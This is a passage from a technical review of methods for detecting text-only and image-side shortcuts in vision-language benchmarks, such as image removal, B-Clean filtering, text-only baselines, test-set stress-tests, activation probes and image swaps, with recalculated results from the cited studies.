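| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
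| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After correction, the models still keep between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without images, so the main finding holds but is weaker. Asadi and colleagues' own counts don't support one of their stronger claims, that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought. That would require every uncorrected ratio to be above 0.5, and Gemini-3-Pro's is lower on two benchmarks.

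Gemini-3-Pro was also the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy was 5 to 13 points higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's with images and 5 to 13 points lower without them, so better blind guessing didn't raise its ordinary score. Part of the blind loss might come from more frequent refusals, which the counts don't separate from wrong answers.

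Fu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Without images, models with 1 or 2 billion parameters lost 73 to 74% of their accuracy, while those with 30 billion lost 68 to 70%. They suggest that larger language models answer more questions from general knowledge. The loss varied far more between benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 1.6% on RefCOCO, where the task is to describe a marked region of a photograph, but only from 46.5% to 42.7% on MMMU. One model, InternVL3.5-1B, scored 27.3% on MMMU with images and about 35% without. Fu and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model recalls answers from its training, but a score with images so close to chance might only mean that the model processes images poorly.

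### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silent removal, using GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table. In the guessing condition, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to guess from its knowledge and give a reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. Within MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, higher with guessing in 5, and tied in 2.

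Asadi and colleagues think that the two prompts put the model in different modes. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question's text. Otherwise, it produces a plausible image and draws on patterns linking the question's style to its answer. This would explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism. The extra text also asked for a reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image. Either could lower accuracy by itself. Asking for a reason in both conditions would remove one of these explanations, and testing more models would show whether the effect is general.

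Whatever the cause, a filter that removes only the questions a model answers correctly when told to guess leaves in questions that the same model answers correctly when the image is silently removed. Asadi and colleagues cite MicroVQA, whose designers used this kind of filter against language shortcuts. GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of its questions correctly without the images, against 20% for random guessing. A claim that every question on a benchmark requires the image has therefore been shown only for the models and prompt that its designers used to check.

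### B-Clean and the cost of lucky guesses

To get around this, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which uses silent removal and starts from the models being compared.

1. Test every model on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training data, and remove whatever it can answer as well.
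4. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without the optional step. The arrows show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
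| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but much of that could be luck. The calculations in the rest of this paragraph and the next two are not in the paper. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers all get it wrong 51% of the time (0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove 49% of a five-option benchmark whose text contained no clues to the answers, and 58% of a four-option one. Real models have similar guessing habits, so their lucky guesses overlap and luck removes somewhat fewer questions. Still, if Gemini-3-Pro knew some answers on MicroVQA and picked at random otherwise, 177 of its 335 correct blind answers would be lucky guesses.

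The same selection can push scores below chance. GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 questions in the cleaned MicroVQA correctly (15.4%), while random guessing would get 48. The cleaned set contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. When the image doesn't help, it will often repeat the same wrong guess, and the filter has removed the lucky guesses that would normally bring it up to 20%. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero on a set filtered by its own answers. The shortfall of 11 questions is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could also be random variation. The two Gemini models' 53 and 56 correct answers are not clearly above 48 either, so the cleaned MicroVQA is a poor basis for ranking them.

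B-Clean also discards questions on which the image helped. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 335 without, so the image must have turned at least 382 wrong answers into right ones. Only 56 of those questions are in the cleaned set. The filter removed the rest, at least 85%, because one of the other two models had answered them correctly without the image. The remaining questions are hard for all three models, which partly explains the large falls in accuracy.

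Asadi and colleagues say that the filter may miss compromised questions, that the scores are not absolute measures, and that models that took no part in the filtering can't be compared with those that did. They also say that a high removal rate does not necessarily mean a poor benchmark. These caveats don't cover questions removed because a model guessed correctly. Requiring the same model to answer a question correctly in three blind runs before removing it, with the options in a new order each time, would cut the share of five-option questions a random guesser removes from 20% to 0.8%.

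The removal rate is also easy to misread. No single model in the B-Clean experiment answered more than 49.6% of the questions without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) summarises *Mirage* as finding that at least one frontier model answered three quarters of them, which is true only if "at least one" can mean a different model for each question.

### How much of a gain survives a blank image

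These results describe finished models. To see how much of a gain remains without images, researchers have to test the model without them both before and after training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They used GRPO to train each model on geometry problems with their diagrams, then tested it on four mathematics benchmarks with real images and with blank ones. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

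| Benchmark | 3B, real images | 3B, blank | 7B, real images | 7B, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MathVerse | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| MathVista | 7.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| WeMath | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Average | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The average image-dependent gain is therefore 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. For both, accuracy rose about half as much on blank images as on real ones. These models were trained with real images, so the blank-image gain is ungrounded only in the sense that it doesn't need the image at test time. The totals don't show whether the two gains came from the same questions, so they don't establish that half of the real-image gain is ungrounded.

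The results vary enough across benchmarks to make the averages fragile. On MathVista, the blank-image gain was a tenth of the ordinary gain for the 3B model and nine tenths for the 7B model. There is no obvious reason for model size to reverse the result on the same questions. Because there is only one set of scores and the gains are a few points, some of this variation is probably noise from the training run or the questions.

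MathVerse can help check whether the subtraction measures vision, because it presents each problem in versions that move information from the text into the diagram. For the 7B model, the version with the most text had by far the largest ordinary gain, 5.0 points, and a blank-image gain of 1.8. The image-dependent gain was therefore 3.2 points on the version that needs the diagram least. On the "vision intensive" version, the ordinary gain was 0.8 and the blank-image gain was 1.5, so the image-dependent gain was −0.7. If training had mainly improved diagram reading, the image-dependent gain should be larger on the vision-intensive version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training strengthened general reasoning, which fits these figures better.

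Refusals can distort the calculation even more. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes training that eliminates invented descriptions of blank images but also makes the model refuse some valid ones. Suppose such training left accuracy with images at 60% and cut blind accuracy from 40% to 0% because the model now refused. The gap between the two would grow from 20 points to 60, an image-dependent gain of 40 points, although the model saw no better than before. Refusing when the image is missing makes a model more honest, but a study of visual gains has to separate that improvement from better vision.

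### Reading the behaviour from activations

Follow-up work has mostly built on *Mirage* rather than disputed it. *Mirage* left open whether a model that has the image still answers as if it did not. The answer alone can't show this, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property from those numbers.

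To train the probe, the researchers needed examples of both kinds of answer, which they got by removing the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image. They also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times and looked for questions where different wordings led to different labels. This gave them pairs with different labels but the same image and nearly the same question, so the probe could not simply learn which topics led to which label.

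The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained on these pairs and of a classifier that used only the words of the response. The test sets had equal numbers of both labels, so guessing gives 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, words only | Qwen3 32B, probe | Qwen3 32B, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
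| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes did better than the words in every case, but by only 1.3 and 3.0 points in two of them, on test sets of at most 100 examples. The signal on VQA-RAD looks real. A second kind of probe, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 71 to 97%. This result calls for caution because, if the run without the image included the model's own response, the probe could have detected the refusal that defined the label.

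Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this on the stronger signal on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain little text to guess from. They measured how much the question changed the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a bare "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely on average. However, if the simplest version of the theory were right, training probes separately on questions that do and don't appear to need the image should have improved the results, and it didn't. The researchers rightly call the distinction a hypothesis, since they didn't alter any activations to see whether the answers changed.

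They also tried B-Clean's criterion as a label, counting a question as safe if the model could not answer it correctly without the image. Probe accuracy dropped substantially. We would expect this if the criterion mixes lucky guesses with real knowledge, but other label noise would have the same effect.

More fundamentally, a model may read an X-ray correctly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without the image. Removing the image then leaves the answer unchanged, and the test wrongly labels the image as unused. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict the test's results, including such errors.

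### When any picture of a road will do

Taking the image away exposes shortcuts that work from the text alone, as long as the model answers instead of refusing. It misses shortcuts that rely on the image, either alone or combined with the text, and format gains or better reasoning can look like better vision under this test.

In the driving comparison, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was an extreme case: it always repeated its action when the frame was unchanged and always changed it when the image was blank, noise or missing. The image-dependence score in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* matches the share of frames on which a blank image changes the action, minus the share on which the action changes when the same frame is repeated. MiniCPM gets a perfect 1.0. But it kept its action 98.6% of the time when it received a frame from another scene, so it needed an image of a road but rarely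 the correct one. Training a model to refuse leaves a similar gap. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the invented descriptions that remained after training were responses to real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question.

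## Text-only models as a comparison

A model's blind accuracy depends partly on whether it refuses or guesses when the image is missing. To estimate how much of a benchmark can be answered from text alone, researchers give the questions and answer options to a separate text-only model. This can be an off-the-shelf language model, the language model underlying the vision-language model, or a language model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own questions. Fine-tuning gives the strongest estimate because the model can learn patterns peculiar to the benchmark, such as "2" often being the right answer to counting questions.

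### Off-the-shelf language models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave the text of six benchmarks to 22 language models. Some questions, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", didn't need a picture, and one contained its own answer because it asked for the shape of a "round dirt circle". Without the images, Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the MMMU questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for random choice.

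A text-only model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU when given only the question and 42.4% when the prompt began with two solved examples. On SEED, a benchmark about photographs, its score rose from 8.8% to 40.7%. Random choice scores 24.3% on SEED, so at 8.8% the model must often have refused or answered in a form the scoring program couldn't match. Such a low score is therefore not evidence that the text lacks clues.

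Chen and colleagues used eight of the larger models to build MMStar. They kept a question only if at most two of the eight answered it correctly from the text, which cut 22,401 questions to 11,607. Three experts then helped select the final 1,500. To validate the benchmark, they report that language models score close to chance on it, which is 24.6%. The filter nearly guarantees this for the eight models it used, because if at most two get each question right, their average accuracy can't exceed 25% unless they answer differently the second time. The other 14 models are a fairer test. They scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, so none did much better than chance, though the lowest scores again suggest refusals. The near-zero blind retention that Ye and colleagues later measured on MMStar is better evidence, since their model took no part in the filtering.

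*MMGist* (2026) repeats this kind of screening with five newer models from different providers. It samples eight answers per question from each model, so a single lucky guess has little effect. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a science-diagram benchmark, and 51.2% on MMMU. Correcting for guessing with Chen and colleagues' random-choice figures gives roughly 56% and 37%, which is still high for benchmarks that are supposed to require the image.

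A score at chance is harder to interpret. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about first-person recordings, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,017 four-option questions without the recordings. The model got 23.8% right, and the paper concludes that information leakage is minimal. That is reasonable for cues that Qwen3-8B could already use, but the model had no opportunity to learn which answers are more often correct in this benchmark, so the test can't rule out patterns that another model would learn in training.

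### The language model underneath

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know what training with images adds to the language model that a vision-language model starts from. They compared three scores on the same benchmark: $S_v$ for the vision-language model with images, $S_{wv}$ for the same model without them, and $S_t$ for the original language model. From these they defined multi-modal gain and multi-modal leakage:

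$$MG = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad\qquad ML = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

On MMMU, for example, the language model Mixtral-8x7B scored 25.7%, while Sphinx-X-MoE, which is built on it, scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. The multi-modal gain is 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2 points, and the leakage is 43.6 − 25.7 = 17.9 points, which is nearly all of Sphinx's 19.1-point lead over Mixtral.

The multi-modal gain, $S_v - S_{wv}$, equals the image-dependent gain only when training starts from a language model. A language model can't take images, so its scores with and without them count as the same, and subtracting the blind gain from the ordinary gain leaves exactly $S_v - S_{wv}$. For a later round of training, such as RLVR on a model that already takes images, researchers need the multi-modal gain before and after, and the difference is the image-dependent gain.

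Leakage is a more doubtful measure. Chen and colleagues chose the name because they suspected that test questions had entered the multimodal training data. But training with images also gives a model practice at multiple-choice questions, new general knowledge, and a habit of answering in a readable form, all of which would raise $S_{wv}$ too.

The last of these seems to matter most on SEED. The published leakage values use language models that received no solved examples. The table below also shows the values recalculated from the same paper's scores when the models received two. The last column is not in the paper.

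| Model (language model) | Language model, no examples | Language model, two examples | Vision-language model, blind | Published leakage | Recalculated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-Chat (Qwen-7B) | 7.6% | 32.6% | 36.1% | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE (Mixtral-8x7B) | 13.5% | 35.8% | 39.9% | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| Deepseek-VL (Deepseek-7B) | 13.4% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 23.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 18.3 | 1.6 |

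These are the four largest leakage values on SEED, and most of each disappears once the language model answers in a usable form. On MMMU, Sphinx's leakage falls only from 17.9 to 8.5 points, so the form of the answers doesn't explain all of it. The measure can also be high when a model's blind accuracy is near chance. Monkey-Chat has the highest value on MMStar, 17.6 points, because its blind accuracy is 24.8%, about what random guessing would give, while its language model scored only 7.2%.

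*The Expense of Seeing* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate multimodal models, objects that the maximum in the formula hides cases where training with images damaged the language model. In Chen and colleagues' own results, for example, Gemini Pro scored 35.5% on SEED and Gemini Pro Vision scored 27.9% without images, a loss of 7.6 points that the formula records as zero. The maximum also biases averages upward, because it keeps random errors above zero but replaces those below with zero. Reporting the signed difference would solve both problems.

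The critique's other objection is that the gain measures what a model loses without the image, not how well it extracts information when the image is there. This is right, and it is a familiar limit of partial-input tests. The same critique describes removing inputs as the standard way to evaluate these models, and the subtraction used to compute the gain has lasted better than the leakage measure.

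### A guesser that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues went further and trained a text-only model on the same kind of questions it would be tested on. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions ask, for example, whether a finding is present, where it is, or which diagnosis fits best. The researchers removed the X-rays from 100,000 questions in the public training set and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the text and answers. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions.

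They tested this "super-guesser" on the public test questions and on a private set held back by the benchmark's creators. They report that it outperformed every frontier multimodal model on the held-out benchmark and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings in X-rays it never received, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

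The private set makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. The model must have learned regularities that hold across the benchmark, such as how common each finding is or how the wrong options differ from the right one. A high score on ReXVQA, even one above radiologists' scores, is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

The super-guesser had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so its higher score doesn't show that the radiologists read X-rays badly or that the frontier models were guessing. A radiologist who judges an unclear film on its merits can easily score lower than a model that has learned how often the answer is "no". The frontier models' lower scores hint that they hadn't fully learned these regularities either. Finding out whether a given model relies on the text requires a test of that model, such as the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues.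 It would also help to train a vision-language model on the same 100,000 questions with the X-rays included. If that model did no better than the super-guesser, the benchmark would have little use as a test of vision.

### Training on the test set

ReXVQA has a large training set, but many benchmarks consist only of test questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should train a text-only model on the test questions before releasing a benchmark. They prefer the test set even when similar training data exist, because sampling, question templates and human filtering can give it quirks that other data lack. Their audit, the Test-set Stress-Test, uses cross-validation.

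1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of four parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and record the probability it gives to each correct option. Numerical answers get partial credit for being close.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, so that every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it.

The average over all questions estimates how far the text alone can go, and the score for a single question, $s(x)$, shows how predictable its answer is. Subtracting the score of the same language model before fine-tuning isolates what it learned from the benchmark:

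$$\Delta_{\text{TsT}} = S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{off-the-shelf}}$$

Brown and colleagues audited four benchmarks with the text-only model Qwen2-7B. Fine-tuning raised the model's score by 17.9 points, to about 43, on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos. It raised the score by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which tests counting, position and depth in images. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates. Fine-tuning helped little on MMMU, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. A strong model can answer MMMU questions from general knowledge, but a model has to learn the patterns in VSI-Bench, so detecting both weaknesses requires both a strong model without fine-tuning and a fine-tuned one.

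The VSI-Bench result also shows that an off-the-shelf baseline can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored about 25, which is lower than the 34.0 scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. A designer who tested only the off-the-shelf model could have concluded, as *SuperMemory-VQA* does, that the text reveals little about the answers.

To find out which patterns matter, the researchers also trained a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the object named in the question. It scored 61.4 on questions about an object's longest dimension, while always giving the most common answer scored 29.9. The random forest relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size accurately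 without the video. Ceiling lights are much harder to guess because they average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

An audit can also overstate shortcuts. On CV-Bench, the off-the-shelf model often began its answers with a word instead of an option letter. Marking those answers wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, but the extra points would have come from learning the answer format. Questions about the same room can also end up in both the training and held-out parts, so that a training question reveals something about a held-out one. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions together, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, the project's web page, still lists gains of more than 30 points, compared with 17.9 and 13.1 in the revised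 paper.

### Pruning the predictable questions

Once each question has a score, designers can remove the most predictable ones. Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench in a pilot with hand-written filters for each question type. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%, and released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

The pruned benchmark was tested with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model fine-tuned on 10,000 questions about other rooms, generated with VSI-Bench's templates. Pruning lowered the model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the smaller number of questions does not explain the increase. Automatic pruning within each question type widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7.

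The published scores can also be used to check where the fine-tuned model's own gain came from. The middle row of this table is calculated from the other two and isn't in the paper.

| Questions | With video, before → after fine-tuning | Blind, before → after fine-tuning | Image-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 37.0 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 44.7 | about 1 point |
| Removed, 2,768 | 41.4 → 64.3 | 30.8 → 55.5 | about −2 points |
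| Kept, 2,362 | 31.9 → 48.7 | 20.2 → 32.0 | about 5 points |

Fine-tuning raised the score with video by 20 points, but the score without video rose almost as much. On the predictable questions, the gain was just as large without the video. On the rest, about 5 of the 17 points gained depended on the video. The model therefore seems to have learned something about video, though this barely showed in the score on the full benchmark. The two groups contain different mixes of question types, so predictability may not be the only reason for the difference.

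The table also shows that a benchmark can contain shortcuts that a model doesn't use. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Video scored 25.9 on VSI-Bench without video, although the benchmark's text alone allows a score of about 43. Its language model is from the same Qwen2 family as the audit's, so it could presumably learn the patterns but had not yet done so. An audit of VSI-Bench alone would have raised the same concern about the model before and after fine-tuning, although only the fine-tuned model had picked up the shortcuts.

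Pruning changed the mix of skills the benchmark tests, because the pilot removed 2.3% of the questions in one type and 85.7% in another. Removing questions with common answers can also make other answers common, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the remaining questions. The choice of questions to remove also depends on the model that makes it. The language model picked 200 questions and the forest picked 1,000, but only 68 were picked by both, compared with about 39 expected by chance. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions on which fine-tuning had helped most changed the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by random removal. This is unsurprising because there had been little for the audit to learn.

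### What a text-only model cannot find

Text-only comparisons reveal text priors, answer-option cues and captions left in the prompt if the text-only model is strong enough to use them. They reveal memorised items only if that model has memorised them too. The score difference between a vision-language model and its language model can also include unnoticed gains from format and better reasoning, as it did on SEED.

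Text-only models cannot reveal image-side or joint shortcuts, however much they are trained. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that no probe of this kind detects a cue involving the missing image. In the invented benchmark of indoor and outdoor dogs, a language model could train on every question and still score 50%.

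## Giving the model another item's image

A test for shortcuts that use the image has to keep an image in the input. An image swap does this by pairing the usual question with an image from another test item. Unlike a grey canvas, the new image looks like normal input, so the model is less likely to refuse or fall back on a default answer. But the new image also supplies evidence, which is usually wrong for the question. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost useful information from the original image or followed misleading information in the new one.

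### Lost evidence and wrong evidence

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with four chairs, the question is "How many chairs are at the table?", and the model answers 4. Researchers replace the photograph with a donor image, taken from another item, that shows six chairs. They still mark 4 as the correct answer. If the model now answers 6, it probably based its answer on the donor image. If it answers 2, it has lost the evidence in the original photograph and has not read the donor image correctly. Both answers lower accuracy equally. If the model still answers 4, it may be relying on the question alone or on something the two images share.

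The answer 6 means little if the model would have answered 6 anyway. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, addressed this problem in a study of 13 multimodal models. They first asked each model every question five times and kept a question only if all five answers agreed. They then gave the model a passage that contradicted that answer, either as text or as a picture of the text, and counted the model as following the passage only if all three new answers matched it. The same procedure would work for photographs, with a blank image in the first step.

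Over a whole test set, it is enough to subtract the rate at which the model gives the donor's answer without a swap:

$$\text{following} = p(\text{donor's answer} \mid \text{donor image}) - p(\text{donor's answer} \mid \text{own image})$$

If 5% of answers matched the donor image's correct answer before the swap and 45% match it after, the model's measured rate of following the donor is the difference, 40 percentage points. This calculation requires a known correct answer for the donor image, which many benchmarks lack because each question was written for one picture. It also works badly for yes-or-no questions. When the donor image has the opposite answer, every wrong answer matches it, so a model that errs for some other reason looks the same as one that follows the donor.

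### Choosing the donor

What a swap reveals depends on what the donor has in common with the original image.

| Donor | What stays fixed | Shortcut it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The question, and the presence of a real image | Answering from the text, or from the mere presence of an image |
| Same topic, different answer | Also the subject and general type of image | Answering from the subject of the image |
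| Same answer | The question and its correct answer | Answering from a feature that the donor lacks |

A model with a joint shortcut might answer 4 whenever the question is about chairs and the photograph shows a kitchen. A random donor image, such as a beach with two deckchairs, would probably change the answer, so the model would appear to use the evidence. A kitchen with six chairs would expose the shortcut because the model would still answer 4. The driving study described earlier used a same-topic swap, replacing one road scene with another, and found that MiniCPM-V-4.5 rarely needed the correct frame.

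When the donor image has the same correct answer as the original, a model that uses the evidence should keep its answer. A changed answer on a garden table with four chairs would expose the kitchen rule, but another kitchen with four chairs would not reveal it. A change can also mean that the donor is harder to read, so researchers need to check that people can answer the question from it. The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues uses scans with the same label as donors.

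Images from randomly chosen items are the easiest to obtain, and Gat and colleagues' Perceptual Score averages over them. But a random image differs from the original in so many ways that a drop in accuracy does little to show which part of the original mattered.

### Mismatched photographs in machine translation

Researchers in multimodal machine translation were already using image swaps in 2018 to test whether photographs contributed anything to their systems' translations of sentences. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) tested three systems trained on 29,000 English captions with German translations and photographs. He shuffled the photographs among 1,014 other captions five times and compared the translations with those produced from the right photographs.

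He used two measures. One was Meteor, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference translation. The other was the probability that the system gave to the reference translation. The last two columns of the table below show whether the right photographs gave a statistically significant improvement.

| System | Meteor, right image | Meteor, wrong image | Better on Meteor? | Better on probability? |
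|---|---|---|---|---|
| trgmul | 57.3 | 57.3 | No | Yes |
| decinit | 57.0 | 56.8 | Yes | No |
| hierattn | 55.0 | 53.3 | Yes | Yes |

The text of Elliott's paper counts two of the three systems as sensitive to the image, while its abstract in the ACL Anthology, an online archive, counts one. Only hierattn passed on both measures. It also produced the worst translations of the three, even with the right photographs, so sensitivity to the image doesn't show that a system translates well. Decinit passed on Meteor with a difference of just 0.2 points, which is too small to matter much in practice.

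One of Elliott's examples suggests that hierattn used details from the wrong image. The caption described a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck. The translation added a bald head when the model was given the right photograph, and a Hawaiian shirt when it was given the wrong one. But the wrong photograph doesn't always lower the score. In another example, it produced a shorter translation that scored slightly higher, 35.6 against 35.3.

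Elliott suspected that systems had little need for the photographs in this data, since the German translators had worked without them. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by removing words from the captions in both training and testing. In one experiment they masked the main nouns, about a quarter of all words. Given "a young [v] in [v] holding a tennis [v]", where each [v] hides a word, the text-only system produced a boy in blue with a tennis racket, while the system with the photograph correctly produced a woman in white. Both got the racket right, presumably because the word "tennis" was still in the caption.

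The study also included text-only systems, so we can compare the gain from images with the loss from a swap. The table shows Meteor points for one way of combining text and image, with the nouns masked. The last column is calculated from the other two and is not in the paper.

| Target language | Gain from right images | Drop after swap | Swapped images compared with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
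| Czech | 1.7 | 4.1 | −2.4 |
| German | 2.7 | 6.5 | −3.8 |
| French | 4.2 | 9.7 | −5.5 |

In each language, the wrong photographs lowered the score by more than twice what the right ones had added. If they had only removed the help from the right photographs, the score would have returned to the text-only level, but it fell well below. The drop therefore overestimates the value of the images. Much of the excess probably came from the system using misleading details in the wrong photographs. Some could also have come from the system having learned to rely on useful images and translating badly without them. The text-only score can't rule this out, because it came from a separately trained model.

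The effect depended on how much text was available. When the system received only the first four words of each caption, the correct images added 3.7 points and swapping them lowered the score by 6.4. With the complete caption, the figures were 0.3 and 0.7. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that swaps did much more damage when few words had arrived, in systems that start translating before the sentence ends. A small drop may therefore mean that the text was sufficient, even if the model can use images when the text is incomplete.

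Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, asked why systems with images still did slightly better on complete captions. They built a system that multiplies the image features by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, before adding them to the text features. The gate fell from above 0.5 during training, and by the end it averaged below $10^{-10}$ on every test set, so the system was translating as if there were no photograph.

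The researchers then replaced the image features with random numbers and trained the systems again. Across three test sets and two languages, the three systems beat a text-only system in 14 of 18 comparisons with real images and in 13 of 18 with noise. The published scores for the gated system average 44.3 BLEU with images, 44.3 with noise and 44.0 with text only (BLEU is another measure of similarity to a reference translation). A text-only system with well-chosen weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's parameters small, matched or beat the image systems it was compared with.

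Wu and colleagues concluded that the images had acted as regularisation, which kept the systems from fitting their training data too closely. The noise results make this convincing for complete captions. The gain was ungrounded in both senses, because it did not depend on the image at test or on the content of the images in training. Swapping images at test could have shown only that the gain did not depend on the test image.

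The explanation doesn't apply to captions that lack important words. When Wu and colleagues masked words for visible things, the text-only system scored 11.4 BLEU, and the gated system scored 11.4 with noise and 14.8 with real images.

Later work improved the choice of donors. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test set of ambiguous sentences with a separate image for each translation. For example, an English sentence about a bat needs a different French word for the animal and for the sports equipment. Because the correct translation for each image is known, the test can directly measure whether a model follows the image. However, studies use the older terms loosely. *Bridging the Gap between Synthetic and Authentic Images for Multimodal Machine Translation* (2023) describes a test with "incongruent" images, but the test sets the image features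 to zero, which makes it a blank-image test.

### Swapping the stored image during an answer

The translation studies swap the photograph before the system starts. In a model that reasons at length, researchers can also swap it partway through to find out when the model uses the image. As a vision-language model processes an image, each layer stores numbers called keys and values for every image token, which the model uses again as it writes. In *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the keys and values for the image but kept those for the text.

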